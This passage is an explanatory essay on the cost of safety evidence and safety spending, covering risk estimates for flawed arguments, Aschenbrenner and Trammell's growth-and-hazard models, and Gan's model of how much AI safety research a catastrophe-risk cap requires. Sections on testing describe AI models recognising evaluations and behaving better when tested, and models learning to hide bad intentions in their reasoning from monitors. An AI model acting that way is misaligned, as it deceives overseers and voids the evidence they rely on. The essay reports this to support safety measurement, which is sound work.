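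That outcome bears on the number in the formula that is hardest to estimate, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, which allows a probability of about 1.5 in 10 million that all 6.5 billion people on Earth would die. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They see no good basis for such a low figure. A physicist who thinks that almost any correction to the argument would leave its conclusion unchanged could reasonably choose a far lower one. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it makes extremely small risk estimates hard to take literally. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific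 Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10^(−36).

This reasoning applies only where someone can describe how the harm might happen. It doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, for example, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for the pencil to cause such a disaster, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one.

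Several independent arguments together can support a lower estimate of risk than any one of them alone. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those that cosmic rays create would have been just as dangerous to the Earth, which has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

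Suppose that two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that either one, if sound, rules the disaster out. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when every argument offered is flawed, the risk is one in a million with one argument and one in a billion with two. If 5 percent of the flaws are shared, perhaps because both arguments use the same data, the risk with two is about 50 in a billion. That is still 20 times lower than with one argument, but a third argument with the same shared flaws would reduce the risk by almost nothing. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend using different theories, having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to assess the risk objectively and another to try to show that the danger is real.

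### Why evidence costs more as capability grows

A more powerful technology usually needs a stricter limit on failures, because each failure does more damage. If people will accept an expected loss of one dollar per hour of operation, a system whose failures each cost $1 million needs 3 million hours of testing without a failure, and one whose failures each cost $100 million needs 300 million hours. At a constant price per test hour, the cost of testing grows in proportion to the potential damage. This part of the safety tax therefore stays constant if damage grows in proportion to capability, and rises if damage grows faster.

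Rapid progress also leaves less time to collect evidence. If a thousand copies of a system run for a year without failure, developers can rule out a failure rate higher than one in 2.9 million hours. If a new version replaces them after three months and the old results no longer apply, developers can rule out only rates higher than one in 730,000 hours. They can carry over some evidence from the previous version if the changes are small, but a large jump in capability may force them to start again.

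An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that boilers and bridges don't have. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model gets through 3,000 trials without doing anything dangerous. By the 3/p rule, its rate of dangerous behaviour is below 1 in 1,000. But if it recognised 90 percent of the trials as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only the other 300 count, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised them all, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and running more of the same tests won't help. Developers then have to pay for more realistic tests, which a more capable model will presumably also be better at recognising.

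OpenAI addressed this in guidelines for training advanced models that it published in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking those that do so too often. OpenAI also wants to preserve another source of evidence, the step-by-step reasoning many models write before they act, where a monitor can sometimes find a bad intention even when the model does nothing wrong. It advises developers to keep this reasoning from the automated graders that reward a model during training, because the model might otherwise learn to hide such intentions.

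### Safety cases

Developers need a way to combine test results, design evidence and monitoring into one judgement. Many safety-critical industries use a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. The developer must state its claims and how the evidence supports them, so critics can challenge specific points. But the argument may be wrong, and the chance of that limits how much confidence a safety case can justify.

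In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It said these requirements slow its releases, and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

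Gathering evidence of safety also takes time, and the delay can begin before a model exists. While OpenAI's biggest training run was on hold in August 2026, the company said it would first use smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Developers can learn more about a large run from a small one when the two are more alike, but a large run is worth paying for mainly because its result should be different.

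## How fast must safety spending grow with the economy?

Growth economists study the cost of safety for a whole economy, where new technologies keep arriving and output keeps rising. If people produce a hundred times as much as they do now, they will need more safety work to keep the danger of destroying themselves from rising. How much more they need depends on whether growth adds to the danger faster than safety work reduces it.

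### A hazard rate for the whole economy

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models an economy with two sectors, each with its own workers and scientists. One makes the goods people consume. The other makes safety goods, such as pollution controls, laboratory protections and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Consumption adds to the danger because producing more can mean more carbon emissions, more powerful AI or more hazardous biotechnology.

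Let Y be the yearly output of consumption goods and Z the yearly output of safety goods. (The paper uses different symbols.) Disaster here means human extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss, and its yearly hazard rate λ is:

λ = λ₀ × Y^e × Z^(−b)

Here λ₀ is a constant, the exponent e (not the number 2.718) measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and b measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If e is 1.5, doubling consumption makes the hazard 2.8 times as high. If b is 1, doubling the output of safety goods halves the hazard.

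The hazard stays constant if Z^b grows in proportion to Y^e. Taking the b-th root of both gives the required growth in safety output:

Z grows in proportion to Y^(e/b)

If e/b is 1.5, a hundredfold rise in consumption requires a thousandfold rise in safety output, because 100^1.5 is 1,000. A society that began with 1 unit of safety for every 100 units of consumption would end with 10 for every 100. If consumption grows by 3 percent a year, the hundredfold rise takes about 156 years, and safety output has to grow by about 4.5 percent a year.

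The third invented technology, whose required safety investment was 0.05 × C^1.2, had a rising safety tax for the same reason. But Y and Z are yearly outputs, while C and S are running totals, so the ratio of Z to Y isn't quite a safety tax.

Safety spending may also grow more slowly than safety output, because scientists find better ways to produce safety. Suppose that in the long run, doubling the number of scientists in a sector doubles what each of its workers produces. Raising the ratio of safety to consumption tenfold then takes only about 3.2 times as many workers and 3.2 times as many scientists in safety, relative to the numbers in consumption.

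### The scale effect

If a society always assigns the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, both sectors in Aschenbrenner's model grow at the same rate in the long run. When both become n times as large, the hazard is multiplied by n^(e − b). He calls e − b the scale effect.

After the economy grows a hundredfold, the hazard is ten times as high if e is 1.5 and b is 1, but a tenth as high if e is 1 and b is 1.5. It stays the same only if e and b are equal. According to Aschenbrenner, earlier economic models of catastrophe implicitly assumed that they are equal, because in those models a permanent tax of a constant percentage was enough to prevent each kind of disaster.

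The formula uses total output rather than output per person because the climate responds to total emissions and a nuclear winter would depend on the total number of weapons. Population growth therefore adds to the scale effect. If output per person grows by 2 percent a year, the population grows by 1 percent, and e − b is 0.5, the hazard rises by about 1.5 percent a year and doubles about every 46 years, even though the share of resources going to safety never falls.

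### Why a constant hazard isn't enough

Even a low hazard makes disaster almost certain eventually if the hazard never falls. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. A society has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its hazard, added up over all future years, is finite.

The hazard must also fall fast enough that its total over all future years is finite. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent a year and declines as 0.1/(100 + t), where t is the number of years from now. The hazard approaches zero, but its total grows without limit, so the chance of survival also falls towards zero. That chance is 63 percent after 10,000 years and 40 percent after a million. If the hazard instead halves every century, its total approaches 0.144, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 87 percent.

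The next table assumes that consumption grows by 3 percent a year, e is 1.5, b is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year.

| Yearly growth in safety output | Hazard | Chance of surviving 200 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Rises 1.5% a year | 29% | 0% |
| 4.53% | Constant | 82% | 0% |
| 5% | Falls 0.4% a year | 88% | 80% |
| 6% | Falls 1.4% a year | 93% | 93% |

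Over 200 years, there is little difference between 4.53 and 5 percent growth in safety, but in the very long run it decides whether survival is possible at all. (Surviving indefinitely means only that people don't destroy themselves. Natural disasters could still end civilisation, though one estimate puts their hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year.)

If safety output keeps growing faster than consumption, it eventually makes up most of the economy. If safety output grows 5 percent a year and consumption grows 3 percent, a ratio of 1 to 100 between them becomes 1 to 1 after about 240 years. Once safety makes up most of the economy, it can grow no faster than the economy, so consumption has to grow more slowly if safety is to keep outgrowing it. In one case Aschenbrenner solves, the share of workers who make consumption goods shrinks towards zero, yet consumption per person keeps rising because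 the remaining workers become so productive. Some readers found it implausible that nearly everyone would work in safety. Others could imagine excellent but very dangerous products, with most people employed to monitor how others use them.

### Why a richer society may buy more safety

A society might accept this shift because people value safety more as they grow richer. Aschenbrenner took the idea from the economist Charles Jones, whose *Life and Growth* (2016) models goods that help individuals live longer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but an extra year of life becomes more enjoyable as they consume more. So people who already consume a lot gain more from living longer than from consuming even more each year.

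Suppose consumption c is measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living, and the value of a year is 1 − 1/c. Someone has a 0.1 percent chance of dying this year and can pay to remove it. Counting only this year's benefit, they would give up 0.1 percent of their consumption if c is 2, 1.9 percent if c is 20, and 17 percent if c is 200.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In this example, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. Aschenbrenner finds that if this value falls much more slowly, and safety goods reduce the hazard more strongly than consumption raises it (b is greater than e), the best share of workers to put into safety shrinks towards zero. When b is greater than e, the hazard falls exponentially to zero even if that share stays fixed, so no special effort on safety is needed.

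*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later version of the 2019 paper, uses a simpler model of the economy. Technology improves at a constant rate, without the ever-growing population that drives growth in the 2019 model. New technology raises the maximum possible consumption, A, and a planner chooses the fraction of it, x, that people get. Raising either A or x raises the hazard.

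Suppose the hazard λ is 0.00001 × A × x² a year, actual consumption is C = A × x, and a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, as before. Suppose also that avoiding a catastrophe preserves a future worth 50. Giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers well-being by 0.01/C. It also cuts the hazard by about 2 percent, which is worth 0.02 × λ × 50, or λ. The planner should keep giving up consumption until the hazard falls to 0.01/C. If the hazard is already lower, the planner should give up nothing.

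| Possible consumption A | Share given up | Actual consumption C | Yearly hazard | Yearly hazard if nothing is given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 32 | 0% | 32 | 0.032% | 0.032% |
| 100 | 54% | 46 | 0.022% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 0.010% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 215 | 0.005% | 10% |

The hazard triples at first because people are still poor enough to accept each new danger in exchange for more consumption. After that it falls, even though the available technology keeps getting more dangerous. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have found a similar rise and fall in models of pollution. The years around the peak are what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". The value of the near future is enough to turn the curve down, even if the planner cares little about distant generations.

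There is some evidence that rich countries have started to put more weight on safety. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, and that research spending on alternative energy has risen. Clancy calls this evidence correlational. Most of it concerns dangers to individuals, who benefit directly from their own medical care. A person who pays to prevent human extinction gets only a tiny part of the benefit, so spending to prevent it could lag far behind.

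Forecasts of engineered pandemics also show a rise and fall. In a tournament that Clancy describes, about 170 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The experts' median was 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. Counted from 2022, when the tournament took place, this is roughly 0.15 percent a year until 2030, 0.35 percent a year until 2050 and 0.05 percent a year after that. The superforecasters' figures work out to about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.05 percent a year over the same periods, so their estimate of the risk hardly falls after its peak. The forecasts don't show why the experts expect the later decline, which could come from better vaccines rather than greater wealth.

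### Time spent in danger

If danger rises and then falls as technology advances, the total risk depends on how fast people get past the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider state risk, which builds up with the time spent at each level of technology. The cumulative hazard is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard at each level times the time spent there, so moving through every level twice as fast halves it.

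In the example above, suppose possible consumption starts at 10 and grows by 2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then about 0.059, which means a 5.7 percent chance of catastrophe. At 4 percent growth, the chance is 2.9 percent. Faster growth raises the hazard sooner, so it may look reckless to people living through it, but it also makes the safer period start earlier.

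Permanent stagnation is the worst option in this model. If technology stops at 10, the hazard stays at 0.01 percent a year forever. After about 590 years, the accumulated risk exceeds all the risk the 2 percent path would ever accumulate, and it keeps growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would probably have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

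But 590 years is a long time, so people who care mainly about the next century could reasonably prefer to stay at 10. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that concern for the short term can justify slower progress.

If the hazard never falls far enough for its total over time to be finite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up can't prevent it. In this model, speeding up either lowers the long-run risk or leaves it unchanged. A permanent speed-up can sometimes make an infinite total finite, so that catastrophe is no longer certain.

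### Danger from progress itself

Some dangers come from developing a technology, such as an experiment with a new virus or the first run of a powerful AI system. This transition risk stops if progress stops. In slides for a conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) modeled this part of the hazard as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power m. Doubling the speed makes the hazard 2^m times as high for half as long, so the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is multiplied by 2^(m − 1).

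If m is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. Jones's Russian roulette model is an example, since each discovery carries the same risk whether it comes early or late. If m is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. This could happen if researchers run so many dangerous experiments at once that they have no time to learn from one before starting the next.

When m is greater than 1, faster growth reduces state risk but increases transition risk. For example, getting through a dangerous range of technology at a growth rate of g percent a year might carry a cumulative hazard of 0.04/g from state risk and 0.01 × g from transition risk.

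| Growth rate | State risk | Transition risk | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.400 | 0.001 | 33% |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 3.9% |
| 4% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.100 | 9.9% |

The safest growth rate here is 2 percent. More generally, if the two parts are s/g and q × g, the safest rate is the square root of s/q, which is above zero whenever there is any state risk. The current version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk.

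Faster growth isn't always safer. In the table, an economy that already grows by 4 percent a year would be safer if it slowed to 2 percent, although 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, concludes that slowing down reduces risk only under "extremely narrow conditions". To choose between speeding up and slowing down, people would need to know how the present growth rate compares with the safest one, which depends on the sizes of s and q. Gan applies the same division to a single AI company and calls the two parts state hazard and step hazard.

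### When faster growth is more dangerous

The case for growth is weaker if safety policies and tools improve over time regardless of what happens to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but the cumulative hazard is infinite, so catastrophe is certain. Safety could improve with time like this if it depends on research with the serial depth that Ord describes, where each step has to wait for the one before.

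Their main argument also compares speeding up all technology with slowing it all down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that differential technological development, the policy Bostrom recommends, may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than any change in overall speed. The same follows from Aschenbrenner's original formula, in which stagnation makes eventual catastrophe certain only if safety output stagnates too. If consumption stopped growing but safety output kept growing by 3 percent a year, with b equal to 1, the hazard would fall by about 3 percent a year and the cumulative hazard would be finite.

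In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, a commenter doubts that hurrying makes sense if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, as it might be for advanced AI. Suppose getting past the peak carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the present hazard is 0.01 percent a year. If technology stayed at its present level, the same risk would take almost 14,000 years to build up. But waiting alone wouldn't lower the peak, because the danger would still be there when progress resumed. The commenter suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without reducing growth, which would lower the peak. A pause could also lower it if people used the time to develop safeguards.

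Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also depends on competent policy. If governments respond badly enough to new dangers, faster growth can raise the total risk, because greater wealth no longer leads to enough safety. The result would also fail if existing technology posed no risk, since stagnation would then be perfectly safe. They think this is unrealistic because nuclear weapons already exist.

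### How far to trust the formula

The biggest weakness of the 2019 model is that nobody has good evidence for its hazard function. To estimate e and b from history, researchers would need to know how much safety the world has produced, which would be hard to reconstruct, and how likely the world was to destroy itself each year, which would be close to impossible. There is also no strong reason to think that the hazard is a simple product of two powers.

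Even perfect measurements of e and b today might not apply later. If current safety methods are weak but future ones will be much better, today's values would show e far greater than b and wrongly imply that catastrophe is unavoidable. People can also switch from dangerous products to safer ones, keeping the same standard of living with less risk, which in effect lowers e. The formula also leaves out which technologies arrive first and how stable the main institutions are, though the actual risk may depend mostly on these factors.

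Another objection is that the danger comes from rapid change, while the formula counts only how much people produce. Supporters of the model answer that fast growth needn't be dangerous if enough of it goes to safety. If a country spent ten times as much on electricity, with 20 percent of the increase going to fossil-fuel plants and 80 percent to capturing their emissions, its output would grow quickly without adding to climate risk. This answer works for dangers that come from production but is less convincing for a laboratory accident or an untested AI system. Later versions of the paper added transition risk to deal with such cases.

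Work on making AI more powerful may also be easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe. Extra money and computing power would then speed up the first more than the second. The 2019 model can't represent this, because it uses the same formula in both sectors for how scientists produce ideas. A version with a different formula for each sector could, but nobody knows what numbers to put into it.

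The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the idea of a time of perils because its supporters mostly assert it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this was true and offer their model as an economic reason to expect the danger to fall. Thorstad also criticised an earlier draft of the model, and they believe the 2024 version avoids the problem he raised. The model shows that a temporary peak in danger doesn't require a long list of special assumptions about future inventions, but not that the world is near such a peak or that the decline will be fast enough.

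Perhaps the most serious objection to the model is that it assumes a single planner who weighs consumption against survival. Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals to fight a war, and would have prepared much better for COVID-19. Real countries share the benefits of safety with everyone else, and they may take large risks because they fear falling behind a rival. Greater wealth does little to remove that fear. Defenders of the model reply that neglect of future generations, which the model includes, may be the largest cause of underspending, and that its results describe the best case, in which countries coordinate. Critics answer that people alive today have enough reason to pay for a great deal of safety just to protect themselves, so the failure to cooperate must explain much of the shortfall.

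## How much safety research does a risk limit require?

Growth models follow safety spending over decades or centuries, but a government that limits the risk from one technology needs to know how much safety research developers must finish before their next system is safe enough to run. Gan calculates a minimum for AI. In his model, a government promises to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It also promises to limit how long the cap can delay development, because a long delay would let a rival take the lead.

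The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Developers may reach each level of capability up to 12 months later than they would at full speed, so they have 30 months in total. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses these figures in a worked example and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

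### The minimum

Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, Q, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−Q). Raising Q by ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the hazard, and raising it by ln 10 (about 2.3) cuts the hazard to a tenth.

Let h be the monthly hazard of running the final system if nobody had done any safety research, and let c be the limit. The final system can meet the limit only if:

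h × e^(−Q) ≤ c

Dividing both sides by h and taking logarithms gives the knowledge that developers need:

Q ≥ ln(h/c)

The amount of research required depends only on the ratio of h to c, so it rises by ln 2 whether the system becomes twice as dangerous or the limit becomes twice as strict.

In Gan's scenario, h is 2.82 a month and c is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The final system's hazard has to fall by a factor of 57, so Q must reach at least 4.05, which is 5.8 halvings. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because h covers the danger of running the system (state hazard) but not the danger of developing it (step hazard).

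Under the formula, the answer also depends on how dangerous people think the technology is. Someone who thinks full speed carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, rather than 75 percent, would divide all of Gan's hazards by about 13 and, with the same limit, need only 2.1 halvings. When Gan tries lower estimates of the danger, he tightens the limit in the same proportion, so his requirement doesn't change.

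### From knowledge to months

At full speed, developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. That safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper on international agreements, calculates that after a year at that rate, later hazards are 36 percent of what they would otherwise have been.

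A larger share speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn by studying systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share.

| Share of compute on safety | Learning speed | Months per halving | Months until Q reaches 4.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16.1 | 94 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 | 47 |
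| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 31 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 | 22 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 | 17.2 |

Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 100 percent, a 20-fold increase, increases learning only 2.74-fold. Even if developers use all their compute for safety, they need at least 17.2 months to meet the risk limit. They have 30 months, but a steady 20 percent share would narrowly miss that deadline.

A limit ten times stricter takes about 9.8 more months, or 27 in total. A limit a hundred times stricter would take almost 37 months, but only 30 are available. The strictest limit that anyone could meet in that time is about 0.0024 a month, a twentieth of the one in the scenario. The time required follows the exponential schedule, with months in place of dollars, so even an extremely strict limit doesn't take centuries. A limit of one in a million a month would take at least 63 months, which is still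 more than twice the time available. The AI Futures Project itself calls its example of 1 percent a month per company "enormously high" by the standards of aviation.

### When nobody knows how productive the research is

All these times depend on how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimate that strict regulation could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share. That is a fall in cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. If each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard, a year lowers it from 1.386 to 0.493, and the danger of waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

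The government has to make its promises before it knows whether this rate is right. If safety research is half as productive, the minimum time doubles from 17.2 months to more than 34, which is longer than the 30 months allowed, so no plan can keep both promises. The government can keep both only if research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the fitted value. For a limit ten times stricter, research must be at least 0.90 times as productive.

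Weak safety research can make a monthly risk limit counterproductive. Gan simulates a rule under which developers slow down just enough to stay at the limit and move the compute they save into safety research. With research productivity at a quarter of its fitted value, and the hazards adjusted to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the rule delays development by 52 months and raises the total chance of catastrophe to 95 percent. No month is as dangerous as the last months at full speed, but the danger lasts for many more months. A hazard that stayed at the limit for just 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

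A government could instead fix how developers divide their compute. Development would then finish on a predictable date, but the risk would depend on how productive safety research is. In one of Gan's examples, developers may use only 7.7 percent of their compute for capability research and must put 25 percent into safety. At the fitted productivity, this rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 59 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the same rule raises the chance by about 5 points, because developers spend longer at each dangerous level without learning how to make it safer.

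### Learn first, then develop

The minimum of 17.2 months isn't workable, because developers would have to put all their compute into safety and would have none left to build the final system. Gan therefore tests a plan he calls learn-then-replay.

For the first 12 months, developers put all their compute into safety research and keep using the system they started with, whose hazard is only about 0.002 a month. Their compute doubles every six months, so after a year they have four times as much. They can then repeat the original 18-month development path with an eighth of their compute instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety. Each level of capability arrives 12 months later than on the original path, and the final system is ready at month 30.

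This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that productivity, Q rises by 1.96 in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months, for a total of 4.74, which is one halving more than the minimum of 4.05. Developers need the extra halving because the step hazard of the final advance is as large as the state hazard, so the total hazard is twice h. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether some other plan would work.

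At its lowest workable productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because compute and quality grow so fast that most of the value comes in the later years.

If the government has good evidence that research is more productive, it can choose a plan with a lower safety tax. The table compares full speed with three versions of learn-then-replay. Its last column gives the safety tax, measured in compute from the first milestone to the last.

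| Plan | Lowest productivity that works | Five-year services lost | Risk at fitted productivity | Safety tax in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the limit | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Learn for 12 months, then 5% on safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% | 126% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% on safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% | 230% |
| Learn for 12 months, then 87.5% on safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% | 786% |

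If the government can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the plan with 7.5 months of learning is enough. Over five years, it costs customers less than a third as much as the most cautious plan. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable even before anyone uses it to improve the research. But at the fitted productivity, the cheaper plan leaves four times as much risk as the most cautious one, because it only just meets the limit.

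The high taxes partly reflect Gan's assumption about diminishing returns. Raising the share during development from 5 to 87.5 percent multiplies the tax by about six but makes learning only 2.6 times as fast during that stage. Gan's plans also use most of the compute late in the period, when developers have many times more than at the start. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) addresses the separate question of whether that compute should come from customers or capability research.

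### When to pause

Doing safety research first reduces the risk at every later stage. If developers pause capability research and move its compute to safety, the safety share rises from 5 to 55 percent. At the start of the 18-month path, a month of this research adds 0.186 to Q, which reduces the remaining cumulative hazard of 1.386 by about 0.258. Running the initial system for another month adds 0.002, so the net reduction is about 0.255.

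The benefit of this kind of pause shrinks as development continues, because less of the danger remains and each month of waiting becomes more dangerous. At full speed, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. After month 16.7, an extra month of pause does more harm than good.

Others think the best time to slow down is late. The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable once AI systems are smart enough to help with safety research and governance. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions developers should move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom could die of disease or old age during a long delay. He also finds that an earlier launch is favoured if safety progress is very fast, because developers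 don't need to wait long, or very slow, because they gain little by waiting.

In Gan's model, a later pause could be better for two reasons. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and early knowledge may lose its value, for example if a method for inspecting today's systems no longer works on their successors. But waiting leaves the systems that developers build in the meantime with less protection.

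The table gives the best time to start a 12-month pause during which 55 percent of compute goes to safety. After the pause, developers follow the rest of the original path, with safety research at its usual share of compute. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

| Research productivity at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk with the best start |
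|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A threefold rise in productivity alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile. If only the other change occurs, and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain is only 0.03 points. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both changes occur together, and even then a pause at the best time lowers the risk by just 3 points more than an immediate one. In these examples, the decision to pause affects the risk far more than the timing does.

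The case for waiting is stronger if AI develops more slowly. When Gan stretches the 18 months to 36, the best time to start a pause in the last case is month 26, which beats an immediate pause by about 6 points. An early pause is still easier to carry out. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait for the first milestone might change its mind, or that people might not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones.

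A monthly limit can also rule out the best time to pause. At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's limit of 0.0492 after 13.1 months, and a pause that starts later can't undo the breach. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard within the limit. Developers would have to spend the first 35.5 months learning, because the early research is less productive and half of what they learn fades.

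With a looser limit of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard within the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final systems, and later ones start after the hazard has already passed the limit. The best start in that window lowers total risk by 43.2 points, while a pause at month 9.2 would lower it by 47.9 points but break the monthly limit.

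### What the numbers depend on

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint that has not gone through peer review. He says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and that he checked the results himself. Readers can verify the formula ln(h/c) in two lines of algebra, but the timing and cost results depend on much longer calculations.

The main inputs are rough judgments. The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to align. Gan adds his own assumptions about the growth of compute, the returns to safety research, and how much of the danger comes late.

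A different guess about what a pause achieves can change the main conclusion. Suppose the 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 60 percent, rather than to 40. Safety research at its usual share would then remove about 3.6 percent of later hazard a month. Gan works backwards from the risk at full speed to find h, so h would also fall to about 1.16 a month. Meeting the same limit would still take at least 31.5 months, so the government couldn't keep both promises.

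Because Gan measures knowledge by how much it lowers the hazard, the exponential form is less of an assumption than it looks. He does assume that each month of research at a given share removes the same fraction of the hazard, however much researchers have already learned. Suppose instead that the first halving takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety, but each further halving requires developers to double their total research, including a head start equal to 2.9 months of work. The hazard after t months is then h/(1 + t/2.9), and reducing it by a factor of 57 takes almost 14 years. Meeting a limit ten times stricter would take about 140 years.

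Safety research may also be unable to reduce some dangers, much as shared causes keep the failure rate of backup pumps above some minimum. If such dangers made up just 2 percent of the final system's hazard, they alone would come to 0.056 a month, which is above the limit of 0.0492, so no amount of research would be enough.

Gan may be too pessimistic about how much extra compute helps safety research. In his main scenario, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, so researchers learn no faster from the same share when total compute is ten times larger. If the part of learning that uses compute instead grew with the square root of total compute, the minimum time would fall from 17.2 to about 12.5 months, for the same h and c.

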